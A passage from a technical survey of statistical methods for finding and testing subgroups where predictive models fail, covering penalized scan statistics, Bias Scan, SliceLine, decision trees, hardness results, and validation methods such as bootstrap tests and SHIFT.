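For intervals, where C = 1 is the best choice in theory, Walther reports that the penalty makes the scan too insensitive to small regions in samples of realistic size. The highest of 10,000 single scores varies little between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, while the score of the full set has a standard deviation of 1. Once the penalty is subtracted, the highest values that arise by chance therefore come mostly from large regions.

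*Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020) deals with this by multiplying en/|R| by (1 + log|R|)² inside the logarithm, which gives up some power for the largest regions. In the example, this raises the penalty for the 1,000-case interval from 2.57 to 3.86. The interval's expected score after the penalty is then −0.69, almost equal to the −0.67 of the best single case. The best penalty therefore depends on which sizes of failure the auditor most wants to find. Walther also describes a "blocked" scan that needs neither the formula nor a choice of C. It groups regions whose sizes are within a factor of two of each other, which gives about 14 groups for 10,000 cases, and sets a threshold for each group by simulation.

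There is little evidence on how much the penalty matters with real data. Ali and colleagues ran their scan with and without it on weekly COVID-19 forecasts for 3,140 US counties in 2021, though they don't give the value of C. They used the regions the scan reported to retrain the forecasting model in four ways, under three caps on region size. The penalized version had the lower error in six of the twelve comparisons. The largest difference was between errors of 0.7885 and 0.8026, where 1 is the error of repeating the previous week's figure. Nobody knew the true regions, so these results can't show which version located them better.

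### Scores that are not normal

All these penalties assume normally distributed noise. Ranking gives unaffected cases normally distributed scores, but when Ali and colleagues repair a model, they apply the same penalty directly to its errors and assume those are normal.

Köhne and Mies (2025), in *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem*, prove that even slightly heavier tails can make the method fail. In their counterexample, each error is usually zero and otherwise drawn from a normal distribution with a large variance. If 10% of 10,000 errors are nonzero, with variance 10, the overall variance is 1, but the largest error averages about 10.2, and a penalty of 4.52 is too small to offset it. As n grows, the highest penalized score increases without limit, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

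One proposal is to divide each regional score by √(log(en/|R|)) instead of subtracting a penalty. The resulting test has been shown to have valid thresholds for a wide range of error distributions, provided the significance level is strict enough. With normal scores, it also favours the right region in the running example, which scores 3.16/1.82 = 1.74, while the best single case scores 3.85/3.20 = 1.21. But with the heavy-tailed errors, the largest single error would still score 10.2/3.20 = 3.2 and win. An auditor who wants to locate a failure, not just test for one, is probably better off ranking the errors first.

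## Searching through the possible regions

The penalty determines which region scores best, but the scan still has to find that region among all the candidates. The choice of region family largely determines how long the search takes, limits which failures the scan can find, and affects whether people can understand the result.

Ali and colleagues leave this choice open. Their examples are balls and families based on what the auditor already knows about likely failures. Some common choices compare as follows for 10,000 test cases.

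| Region family | Number of candidates | Example of a reported region |
|---|---|---|
| Balls centred on a test case | up to 100 million | The 400 patients most similar to patient 4,071 |
| Intervals of one feature | up to 50 million | Ages 60 to 75 |
| Boxes on two features | up to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | Ages 60 to 75 with blood pressure 140 to 160 |
| At most one value for each of four attributes with five values | 1,295 | Ages 60 to 69 in district 3 |
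| Any set of values for each of the same attributes | 923,521 | Ages 20 to 29 or 60 to 69, in district 3 or 5 |
| Leaves of a decision tree five levels deep | at most 32 per tree | Over 67, with low blood pressure, treated abroad |

Balls generalize the circles on Kulldorff's cancer maps. For each centre, the program sorts the other cases by distance and keeps a running total, which gives the score of every radius in one pass. But the auditor needs a single measure of distance that combines age, income and blood pressure. A doctor would also find it hard to use a region described as "similar to patient 4,071". Balls also fit badly when a failure affects a narrow age band at every level of blood pressure.

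Boxes are much easier to read, but each extra feature multiplies the number of candidates by about 50 million.

### A grid of endpoints for intervals

A computer can score 50 million intervals quickly, but a significance test may repeat the scan on thousands of simulated datasets, so a shorter list of candidates saves time. Kou shortens it by allowing only intervals whose endpoints lie on a grid, with a coarser grid for longer intervals.

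Level ℓ of the grid covers intervals that contain more than n/2^ℓ cases and at most twice that many. Their endpoints must be multiples of

$$d_\ell = \frac{n}{6\sqrt{\ell}\;2^\ell},$$

rounded up to a whole number. The levels stop when intervals are down to roughly log n cases, and the scan checks every interval shorter than that.

With 10,000 cases, candidate intervals of 626 to 1,250 cases start and end at multiples of 53. Suppose the model fails on an interval of 1,000 cases. Unless that interval lies at the very end of the data, some candidate has both ends within 26 cases of the true ones. By the overlap formula in the previous section, that candidate keeps at least 97% of the true interval's expected score. In the earlier example with μ = 0.1, its expected score is at least 3.08, compared with 3.16 for the true interval.

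Level ℓ has about 6√ℓ · 2^ℓ starting points, each with about 6√ℓ possible ends, which gives about 36ℓ · 2^ℓ intervals. The count slightly more than doubles from one level to the next, so the last few levels contain most of the intervals, and the sum over all levels is a constant multiple of n. The short intervals add at most about 2n log n, so the total grows like n log n instead of n². For 10,000 cases, the grid contains about 335,000 intervals.

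The factor √ℓ makes the grid relatively finer for short intervals, which need a higher score to be detected and so lose more from the same relative misplacement. These two effects roughly cancel, so an interval that is only just detectable loses a few tenths of a point from its expected score, whatever its length. Kou's boundary for the weakest signal that any method can locate allows for a bounded loss, so the grid scan can still locate signals down to that boundary.

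Kou's method can also find several failing intervals, provided they are few and far apart. It reports the best interval, deletes every candidate that overlaps that interval, and scans again until no remaining score passes the threshold. If a model failed for patients aged 20 to 25 and 70 to 75, the method would find both groups.

For rectangles on an n-by-n map, the same idea cuts the time needed to search about n⁴ candidates to n² log² n. That is nearly proportional to the number of cells on the map, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with ten bins each give ten billion cells, nearly all of them empty in a test set of 10,000.

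### Bias Scan

Zhang and Neill define subgroups by recorded attributes, allowing any set of values for each one. Their method, Bias Scan, audits a classifier that gives person i a probability p̂ᵢ of some event, such as a new offence. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

If the predictions are correct, the odds of the event are p̂ᵢ/(1 − p̂ᵢ). The alternative is that everyone in subgroup S has odds q times as high. Multiplying the odds by q changes the probability from p̂ᵢ to qp̂ᵢ/(1 − p̂ᵢ + qp̂ᵢ). The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then log q − log(1 − p̂ᵢ + qp̂ᵢ) for a person who had the event, and the same without the log q for a person who didn't. The score of the subgroup is the sum at the best-fitting q:

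$$\max_q \sum_{i \in S} \left[y_i \log q - \log(1 - \hat p_i + q\hat p_i)\right].$$

A q above 1 means the model underestimated the risk, and a q below 1 means it overestimated the risk. If the model gives 100 people a risk of 50% each and 60 of them have the event, the best q is 1.5 and the score is 2.0. With 600 events among 1,000 such people, the score is 20.1.

Checking every subgroup takes exponential time, but the best set of values for a single attribute is easy to find. Suppose four districts have 100 people each, the model gives everyone a risk of 50%, and the auditor is looking for underestimated risk.

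| District | Events | Values of q above 1 at which the district raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | up to 6.1 |
| B | 60 | up to 2.3 |
| C | 52 | up to 1.2 |
| D | 40 | none |

For a fixed q, the score is a sum over people and therefore also a sum over districts. The best set at that q contains exactly the districts with positive contributions. As q rises from 1, C drops out first, then B, then A, so only ABC, AB and A can win. Their scores are 6.9, 9.1 and 8.2, so the search selects AB without checking the other 12 possible sets.

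The same argument works for any attribute. Its values have a natural order in which the best set always consists of the first few, so an attribute with 20 values needs at most 20 checks instead of 1,048,575. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) describes a version that doesn't fix the direction of the error in advance and needs at most 2v − 1 checks for v values.

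The shortcut also works for the Z-scores from the earlier sections. At a fixed rise μ, with σ = 1, a case adds μZᵢ − μ²/2 to the log-likelihood ratio, so a value belongs in the subgroup if the average Z-score of its cases exceeds μ/2. However, the penalty for region size isn't a sum over cases, so this argument doesn't cover the penalized scan.

With several attributes, Bias Scan goes through them in random order. For each attribute, it considers all the values again and picks the set that scores highest given the current choices for the other attributes. The score never falls, and the search stops when a full round doesn't raise it.

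The result is a local maximum, which may not be the best subgroup. Suppose the model again predicts 50% for everyone, with 100 people in each of four groups. The event happens to 70 young men, 30 old men, 40 young women and 80 old women. A search that starts from young men, who score 8.2, stays there, because changing only the age or only the sex lowers the score. Old women score 19.3, but the search would have to change both at once to reach them. Bias Scan therefore restarts many times from random subgroups and keeps the best result.

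The user sets the number of restarts. A public implementation in the fairness toolkit AIF360 runs 10 by default, while Boxer and colleagues used 500. Ten is probably too few for an audit with many attributes, and the only drawback of running more is the extra computing time.

In simulations with four attributes of six values each, Zhang and Neill raised the odds for 100 people and compared Bias Scan with a lasso regression on the model's errors. The lasso did better when all 100 people shared one combination of two or three values. When the affected people were spread over several related combinations, Bias Scan detected the problem about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%.

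### What Bias Scan found in recidivism and credit data

Zhang and Neill applied the method to data on 6,172 people scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The tool's risk scores gave too little weight to criminal history. Among defendants with more than five prior offences, the predicted rate of reoffending was 60% and the actual rate 72%. Among those with none, the predicted rate was 38% and the actual rate 29%.

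After adding prior offences to the model, they scanned again. The new model underestimated the risk for men under 25 (50% predicted, 60% observed, 1,101 people). It overestimated the risk for 202 women arrested for misdemeanours whose COMPAS scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 (38% predicted, 21% observed). Both groups passed a bootstrap test, but the second looks less convincing. It is hard to see why the model would fail at scores of 3 and 6 but not 4 and 5, and a scan that can group any set of values can find such patterns in noise.

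Penalizing each extra attribute value makes the subgroups found by the scan simpler to describe. The penalty cut the description of the young men from four attributes to two and lowered their score only from 28.6 to 24.5.

In data on loan repayments, Bias Scan found a subgroup of 825 customers with high credit use and a history of late payments in three categories. A lasso model had predicted that 90% of them would become seriously delinquent, but 79% did. The subgroup made up 1.7% of all customers but 470 of the 496 customers ranked in the riskiest 1%. Correcting the subgroup's predicted odds reduced that number to 286.

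Bias Scan compares predictions with outcomes, so it can miss a difference in error rates between groups. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) adapts it to compare false positive rates by changing only the inputs. They keep only the people who did not have the event being predicted, treat a "high risk" label as the outcome, and use the overall false positive rate as the prediction for everyone.

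Boxer and colleagues' Conditional Bias Scan compares a protected class with similar people outside it. The method first models how outcomes or predictions depend on the other attributes among people outside the class, giving more weight to those who resemble its members. It then uses this model to calculate expected values for people in the class and searches for the subgroup that departs furthest from those values.

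Among men in the COMPAS data who did not reoffend, the false positive rate was 44% for Black men and 19% for others. This adds only a little to what was already known, since the rates for all Black and all other defendants were 42% and 20%. Zhang and Neill had found no significant racial bias in the same tool, but they had tested whether the predicted risks matched the outcomes. Boxer and colleagues also found no significant bias against Black defendants on that test. A less familiar finding is that men aged 25 or over with at most five prior offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and risk scores.

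These comparisons are only as good as the model of expected values, because the scan can flag that model's errors as bias.

### Lattices of attribute combinations

Another approach keeps the descriptions short. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) defines a slice as a group that shares one value for each of a few attributes, such as men with a doctorate. The slices form a lattice, with those defined by one attribute on the first level, those defined by two on the second, and so on.

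Slice Finder starts with slices defined by a single condition. For each slice, it calculates the effect size, which is the difference in average loss between the slice and the rest of the data, divided by a pooled standard deviation. It reports slices that have a large enough effect and pass a significance test. It then adds a condition to each slice it did not report and repeats until it has found as many slices as the user wants.

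Slice Finder never searches within a slice it has already reported. On census data, an income classifier had an average log loss of 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, an effect size of 0.28. With an effect-size threshold of 0.25, Slice Finder could report "men" without searching for smaller groups within it, even if a much smaller group of men caused most of the loss.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, criticize this rule because it can hide the worst slices. Their own program finds the highest-scoring slices exactly. For a slice with |S| of the n cases and a share f of the total error, the score is

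$$\alpha\left(\frac{n}{|S|}f - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right).$$

The first part of the score rewards a high error rate and the second penalizes small slices, with a weight α that the user chooses. SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores, and its pseudocode sets α = 0.5 by default. At that value, the score simplifies to (n/2|S|)(f − 1), where f is the slice's share of the total error. Since f can't exceed 1, the score can't be positive, so α has to be above 0.5 for SliceLine to report any slices. In the scanner example, the affected slice has 500 of the 10,000 images and 135 of the 800 errors, so its score is positive only if α is above 0.89.

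SliceLine saves time by ruling out slices before counting their cases. With α = 0.95, the scanner slice scores 1.31. If patients over 80 account for 60 of the errors, the combination "new scanner and over 80" can't contain more than 60. By default, SliceLine also ignores slices with fewer than 1% of the cases, which is 100 here. The combination and any narrower slice within it can therefore score at most 1.23. That is below 1.31, so SliceLine can skip them all if the user wants only the single worst slice.

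This pruning helps most when the dataset is large. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to image models, using attributes such as gender and how much of a person is hidden from view. It omits the pruning because the datasets are small. *AutoSlicer* (2022) instead expands the slices with the smallest p-values first.

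### Decision trees

A decision tree splits the data in two, then splits each part again, so it checks far fewer groups than a lattice search. But its leaves can't overlap, so if a model fails for men and also for people with doctorates, a tree can't return both groups in full. When Chung and colleagues planted overlapping failures in synthetic data, the lattice search located them more accurately than the tree did. Both did better than clustering similar cases, which often produced groups with no excess error.

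Trees can also miss interactions. The model described earlier, which fails only for black men and white women, has the same accuracy for each race and each gender, so a tree that tests one attribute at a time has no basis for its first split. A lattice search finds both groups at its second level.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, build a tree for clinical risk models. At each node, they sort the patients by one characteristic at a time, such as age. For each age, they compare the share of all deaths that occurred among patients up to that age with the share of all predicted deaths in the same group, and they record the largest gap. To see how large a gap chance can produce, they shuffle the outcome-prediction pairs among the patients 500 times. The tree splits on the characteristic with the smallest p-value, at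 the point with the strongest difference, and stops when no p-value is small enough.

Because the method compares shares, it does not detect when a model overestimates everyone's risk by the same factor. It also adjusts for treatment by estimating what would have happened under a reference treatment. Without this adjustment, if doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk, fewer of them die and a good model seems to overestimate their risk.

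In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time when the model was well calibrated and split 94% of the time when miscalibration was strong. It identified the characteristics involved more reliably than their interactions.

Neher and Wolfson then tested six models of 30-day mortality on 30,510 heart attack patients from the GUSTO-I trial of the early 1990s. The models had similar overall discrimination scores, between about 0.78 and 0.82. This score is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. Yet the trees repeatedly split on age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class, a measure of heart failure. For one of the most detailed models, the tree showed that the model underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the US with no earlier cardiovascular disease and a long time to treatment relief. The model also overestimated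 risk for 5,993 US patients with less severe signs.

Most of these patterns reappeared in held-out patients, especially after leaves with fewer than 50 people were excluded. However, the error control applies to each node separately. Neher and Wolfson have no guarantee for the final tree and describe its estimates as exploratory.

### When no fast search is known

Better programming can't remove all of these compromises. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a family of subgroups is essentially as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, the task of finding a rule in a family that predicts labels somewhat better than a coin flip, if one exists.

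The link between the two problems is fairly simple. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants but 70% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. It must then accept about 48% of the others. The rule "accepted if in the group, rejected otherwise" predicts its decisions correctly 54% of the time. An unequally treated group therefore gives a rule that beats a coin flip, and the proof also shows the converse.

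Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple families, including combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Under standard assumptions, no auditing algorithm for these combinations runs in polynomial time on every data distribution. A computer can check every combination of four attributes, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data despite these worst-case results, and they use linear regression to search for subgroups over 18 attributes.

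Searches can be hard on typical random data as well as on worst-case data, which might be rare. In *Detection and Recovery of Hidden Submatrices*, Dadon, Huleihel and Bendory (2023) study a large table of random noise in which the cells of a hidden block have a higher mean than the rest. If the rows are hospitals and the columns are diagnoses, a subgroup that combines any set of hospitals with any set of diagnoses is such a block.

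Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns of noise with standard deviation 1, and the mean is raised in a block of 100 rows and 100 columns. Ignoring constants and logarithms, no method can recover the block if the rise is below 0.1, and fast methods can if it is above 1. Between those levels, an exhaustive search works, but the number of blocks to check has 484 digits, and there is evidence that no polynomial-time method succeeds. This hard range disappears if the block's rows and columns must be consecutive, because there are then few enough blocks to check them all. Boxes on ordered features are therefore easier to search for, as well as being easy to read.

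Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) find similar gaps for data on pairs, such as transfers between bank accounts, in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*. Suppose a fraud model fails on every transfer within some unknown group of 100 accounts out of 10,000. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, an exhaustive scan can detect a rise of about 0.1 standard deviations, while the best known fast tests need about 1. With ten such separate groups, the fast tests also need only about 0.1, because the failure can be detected from the average over all pairs.

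They also find gaps for "thick" paths, in which each account connects to several of its neighbours along the path. They find no gap for ordinary paths or for stars, in which all the pairs share one account. The hardness claims assume a conjecture that if a certain class of simple polynomial tests fails, every fast algorithm fails too. Choi and colleagues note that counterexamples show the conjecture doesn't hold in full generality, so the gaps are strong evidence of hardness but not a proof.

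The recovery theorems of Ali and colleagues concern the highest-scoring region in the whole family. A local search such as Bias Scan may stop at a lower-scoring region, and then the theorems don't apply. An auditor can test for this by raising the error scores in a known region and running the search. The highest-scoring region must score at least as high as the known one, so if the reported region scores lower, the search failed to find the maximum. More restarts or a smaller family may then help.

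## Testing whether a found region is real

A scan always returns a region, and that region usually looks worse than it is. Suppose a model is wrong on exactly 10% of cases in each of 20 hospital wards, and an auditor checks 100 cases per ward. The worst ward's measured error rate will average about 16%. If the auditor checks another 100 cases from that ward, the expected error rate is 10%.

The scan also overestimates the size of real failures. It is more likely to select a failing region in samples where the region's errors happen to be high, and it sets the region's borders to include nearby cases with large errors. Zhang and Neill searched for subgroups in half of the data from each of several datasets and held out the other half. The subgroups they found were biased in the same direction in the held-out data, but less strongly.

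Small groups are especially likely to look worse than they are because their error rates are noisier. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models of hospital deaths across 158 subgroups, using an index that combines the models' disagreement with the death rate. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest value, 0.307, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Heart patients of all ages had a lower value, 0.193, yet were the only group that both passed the test and had enough data.

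An auditor can estimate how much selecting a subgroup exaggerates its effect, then subtract that amount. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) does this for clinical trials. The method perturbs the data many times and selects the best subgroup again each time to estimate the inflation. It then corrects the original estimate and gives a confidence interval that accounts for the selection.

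### Simulating the whole search

To test whether a region could have arisen by chance, the auditor can run the same search on simulated data in which the model has no failing subgroups. Zhang and Neill do this with a *parametric bootstrap*. They assume that the classifier's probabilities are correct, use them to draw a new outcome for every person, and rerun Bias Scan. The highest score from each simulated dataset shows what the search can find by chance. If 4 of 999 simulated searches score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

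For the two COMPAS subgroups described earlier, the p-value was below 0.005 for the men under 25 and 0.035 for the women arrested for misdemeanours.

The simulated searches must use the same regions, penalty and number of restarts as the real one. The test then remains valid even if the search often misses the best region, because the simulated searches often miss theirs too.

For a scan of Z-scores, the auditor can simulate ranks from random numbers, as described earlier. The simulated data contain no groups that were always hard to predict, so if a scan of global ranks finds such a group, the test may report a change that never happened.

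Shuffling real cases avoids this problem. The auditor pools the calibration and test cases, randomly reassigns them to the two sets, and repeats the ranking and the scan. If nothing has changed, the actual split is one of the possible random splits, so the p-value is valid even if some groups were always difficult. A low p-value may still reflect a new mix of patients rather than a worse model.

### Confirming the region on fresh data

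Another option is to search one half of the data and test the highest-scoring region on the other half. The region is then fixed before the test, so a score Z_R above 1.64 is enough for a 5% false-alarm rate (with σ = 1).

Splitting the data leaves less for both the search and the test. In the earlier example of 1,000 affected cases with μ = 0.1, the expected score falls from 3.16 in the full data to 2.24 in each half. If the search picks exactly the right region, the test on the second half confirms it about 72% of the time. With such a weak signal, however, the search will often pick the wrong region.

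When errors are ranked within regions, the calibration set has to be split too. Otherwise, a region whose calibration errors happened to be low will look bad in both halves.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) calculate bounds that remain valid for whichever group the auditor picks after looking at the results. They resample the cases with replacement many times, each time recording the largest difference between any group's resampled and original performance. A high quantile of these maxima gives a margin of error that holds for all the groups simultaneously.

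The largest deviations would otherwise come mostly from tiny groups, so the method scales each deviation by group size. For groups above a chosen minimum size, the margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases, as in an ordinary confidence interval.

One example uses prediction bands designed to contain 90% of outcomes. A check of 1,275 intervals of the input, using 4,000 cases, found with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% on every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2.

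They use a looser standard for flagging groups than for certifying groups as safe, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false assurance. In the COMPAS data, they tested 58 combinations of race, gender and age for false positive rates more than five points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also separates assessing all subgroups together from flagging individual ones, and limits the expected share of flags that are false.

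### Algorithm 1: testing a fixed list of regions

Ali and colleagues have a procedure, their Algorithm 1, for finding all the changed regions on a fixed list. It takes the conformal p-value of each test case within its region, πⱼ(R), and combines these values into a single p-value for the region:

$$\pi(R) = \frac{2}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} \big(1 - \pi_j(R)\big).$$

This is twice the average of one minus the rank, so a small value is evidence that errors have risen.

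The factor of 2 keeps the p-value valid when the cases are dependent. Suppose two p-values are each uniform between 0 and 1, but are linked so that 5% of the time both fall below 0.05 and add up to exactly 0.05. Their average is then 0.025 with probability 5%, so using it as a p-value would exaggerate the evidence. Doubling it gives 0.05, which is valid.

Next, the algorithm sorts the N regional p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest l for which the l-th p-value is at most lα/N, and reports the first l regions. Suppose α = 0.05 and five separate regions have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the algorithm reports three regions.

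If the regions overlap, the algorithm divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is 2.28 for five regions. With these lower limits, it would report only the first region. In both cases, the false discovery rate among the reported regions is at most α.

### Why more cases don't help Algorithm 1

This guarantee comes at a high price in power. In the Gaussian model with σ = 1 and a large calibration set, one minus the rank of an affected case is, on average, the chance that an unaffected case outscores it. That chance is Φ(−μ/√2), so as the region grows, its p-value approaches

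$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

More cases bring the p-value closer to this limit but can't push the limit down. The regional score Z_R, by contrast, keeps growing.

| μ | Limit of Algorithm 1's p-value | Average Z_R with 100 cases | Average Z_R with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 20 | 63 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 30 | 95 |

In a large region, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if μ exceeds 2.77. If the region is the only changed one on a list of 20, its p-value has to fall below 0.0025, which requires a μ of about 4.3.

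The limit is even more restrictive when the error score is 0 for right and 1 for wrong. In the scanner example from the start, where the error rate on 500 images rises from 7% to 27%, the p-value approaches 0.80. Even if the model got all 500 wrong, the p-value would only approach 0.07.

The procedure can be conservative enough to lose power because of how it converts the average rank into a p-value. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this loss and give it as one reason to look for the single worst region instead, but a better conversion exists. The average rank is essentially the statistic of the rank-sum (Mann–Whitney) test, which Dolin and colleagues list among the standard tests for comparing data from before and after deployment.

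If nothing has changed in a region with a calibration cases and b test cases, the average rank is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b+1}{12ab}}.$$

With 100 of each, the standard deviation of the average rank is 0.041. A μ of 1 raises the average rank to 0.76, more than six standard deviations above 0.5, although Algorithm 1 gives a p-value of about 0.48 for the same data. For the scanner, with 500 images from each period, the average rank rises by 5.5 standard deviations. The rank-sum test already accounts for the shared calibration set, so an auditor could apply the same stepwise rule to its p-values.

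### Asking only whether a bad subgroup exists

Sometimes it is enough to know whether the model fails for anyone, and testing this takes less data than locating the subgroup precisely. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) presents a one-sided test for a model that predicts the probability of an event. The null hypothesis is that, for every kind of person, the true risk exceeds the predicted risk by no more than a tolerance δ.

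The test first uses part of the data to train several models that predict where the true risk is too high. For each model, it sorts the remaining people by predicted excess, largest first, and goes down the list adding up the actual excesses, each weighted by the predicted one. An actual excess is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the sum of the predicted risk and δ. The test statistic is the highest running total reached with any of the models.

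Suppose δ is 5 percentage points and the model predicts a risk of 20% for everyone in a test set of 1,000. The true risk is 40% for 100 of these people and 20% for the rest. With equal weights and perfect sorting, the running total rises by an average of 0.15 per person over the first 100 people, reaching 15, then falls by an average of 0.05 per person to −30 at the end of the list. The problem is therefore visible in the peak of the running total but not in the sum over everyone.

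The test simulates outcomes to find out how high the peak can get by chance. It sets the true risk to the predicted risk plus δ, the worst case that the null hypothesis allows. This controls the false-alarm rate exactly in samples of any size. A version with cross-validation uses the data more efficiently, but its guarantee holds only for large samples and only if the trained models are stable.

Trying several kinds of model reduces power only slightly and can help a lot. In simulations, random forests were poor at finding the errors of another random forest, because the original model had already extracted most of the patterns that forests can detect. Kernel logistic regression, which works quite differently, did better.

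Feng and colleagues applied the test to a random forest that predicts death within a year, trained on data from 250,000 patients at a San Francisco hospital. They repeated the experiment 40 times with test sets of 4,000 to 8,000 patients and a tolerance of 2.5 points. The test detected underestimated risk in up to 100% of runs, more than five times the share for the other methods. In further plots, the affected group appeared to be patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%, but the test does not confirm that description.

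### SHIFT: where performance fell, and why

Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, compares two periods or places and tests for both a failing subgroup and a cause. It uses the earlier division of a rise in error into an outcome shift (a higher error for the same inputs) and a covariate shift (a different mix of inputs). The user chooses a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance τ.

The first stage tests two null hypotheses:

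- In every large enough subgroup, the outcome shift raises the average error by at most τ.
- In every large enough subgroup, the covariate shift raises the average error by at most τ.

SHIFT can't test every subgroup directly, so it splits the data. For the outcome shift, it uses one part to estimate the expected error at each input before and after the change. The candidate subgroup is all inputs where the estimated rise exceeds τ. SHIFT then uses the other part to test whether the average rise in this subgroup exceeds τ, correcting for errors in the fitted models.

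If SHIFT finds a problem, the second stage looks for an explanation involving only a few variables. For a covariate shift, a candidate explanation is that the distribution of these variables changed, while the other inputs still depend on them as before. For an outcome shift, the candidate is that the outcome now depends only on these variables and the pre-change risk.

The null hypothesis in this stage is that the candidate explains the decline, to within τ, in every large enough subgroup. SHIFT flags the candidates for which it cannot reject this hypothesis. In large samples, it flags a correct candidate with a probability of at least 95% at the usual significance level. With little data, it may also flag many wrong candidates because the test is too weak to reject the hypothesis for them.

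In simulations with 8,000 cases from each period, SHIFT detected a subgroup with an outcome shift 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of distribution change. It detected a subgroup with a covariate shift 94% of the time, compared with 0% and 46% for the same two tests. SHIFT recovered the true subgroup with 73.7% accuracy for the outcome shift but only 41.9% for the covariate shift, even though it detected the covariate shift far more often.

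Singh and colleagues then took a neural network trained to predict public health insurance coverage from census data for 3,166 people in Nebraska and applied it to 12,000 people in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and 19.4 points in a subgroup containing half the Louisiana sample. SHIFT detected both kinds of shift and flagged demographic variables as an explanation for each.

They tried three ways of repairing the model. The table shows the percentage of the time that the repaired model ranks a randomly chosen person with coverage above a randomly chosen person without it.

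| Model | Everyone | Subgroup where the original model declined | Subgroup that full retraining harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | – |
| Retrained for everyone on all variables | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Retrained for everyone on employment variables | 73.0 | 64.9 | – |
| Updated only for SHIFT's subgroup and demographic variables | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The targeted update did best, but its overall advantage over full retraining is within the margin of error. Its 95% interval is 72.8 to 76.8, compared with 71.0 to 75.0 for full retraining. The intervals in the last column are much wider and also overlap.

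In a second study, researchers moved a model that predicts hospital readmissions from an academic hospital (7,468 patients) to one that serves mainly poorer patients (6,515). Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients. For both kinds of shift, SHIFT ranked the number of emergency department visits as the top variable. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected it, the test for a covariate shift was no longer significant. Retraining the model could have hidden this mistake without fixing it.

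SHIFT is designed mainly for tabular data, but its first stage also detected drops in accuracy for a model that classifies online comments as toxic or not.

### Guarantees about the reported region

In *Chiseling*, Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025) developed a method for finding a region whose average outcome is above a chosen cutoff. The probability of reporting a region whose true average is at or below that cutoff is at most α. They originally aimed to find people who benefit from a treatment, but the outcome can also be a model's error.

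The method starts with the whole population as the region and gradually cuts parts away. It bases each cut only on cases already outside the region, so the cases inside remain as good as a fresh sample, however complicated the region becomes. After each cut, the method can retrain its model on the newly excluded cases and use it to choose the next cut. The first cut requires some prior knowledge or a small initial sample.

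Ordinary data splitting trains this model only once. In one simulated trial with 1,500 people, chiseling's best result was 38% better than data splitting's best, measured by the region's average excess over the cutoff multiplied by its share of the population.

The analyst may test the region several times as it shrinks, as long as the significance levels α₁, α₂, … satisfy

$$1 - (1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\cdots \le \alpha.$$

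Two tests can each use a level of 2.53% for an overall level of 5%. The tests share many cases, so if one test finds nothing, very high averages in the next become less likely, and each threshold accounts for this. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as right or wrong predictions, the guarantee is exact in samples of any size.

Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2023), in *Optimal Subgroup Selection*, set a stricter requirement that, with probability at least 1 − α, the expected outcome reaches the threshold at every point of the reported region. They divide the input space into small cubes, calculate a p-value for each, and keep the cubes that remain significant after correction for multiple testing. They then report the candidate region within those cubes that contains the most data.

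This guarantee is impossible without knowing how quickly the expected outcome can change from one point to the next, because the expected outcome could drop below the threshold in a gap between the observed cases. Reeve and colleagues prove that if the rate of change is known to be finite but has no known limit, any valid method must return an empty or negligible region with probability at least 1 − α, however strong the real effect is.

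Even with a known limit, the method needs a lot of data when there are many features. In one representative case of the theory, halving the gap between the reported region and the largest valid one takes 32 times as much data with two features and about 8,000 times as much with ten, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Neither guarantee means the method has recovered the true region. The scanner example illustrates this with an error-rate cutoff of 7.5%.

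| Reported region | Average error | Average above 7.5%? | Every point above 7.5%? | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 images | 8% | Yes | No | 19 |
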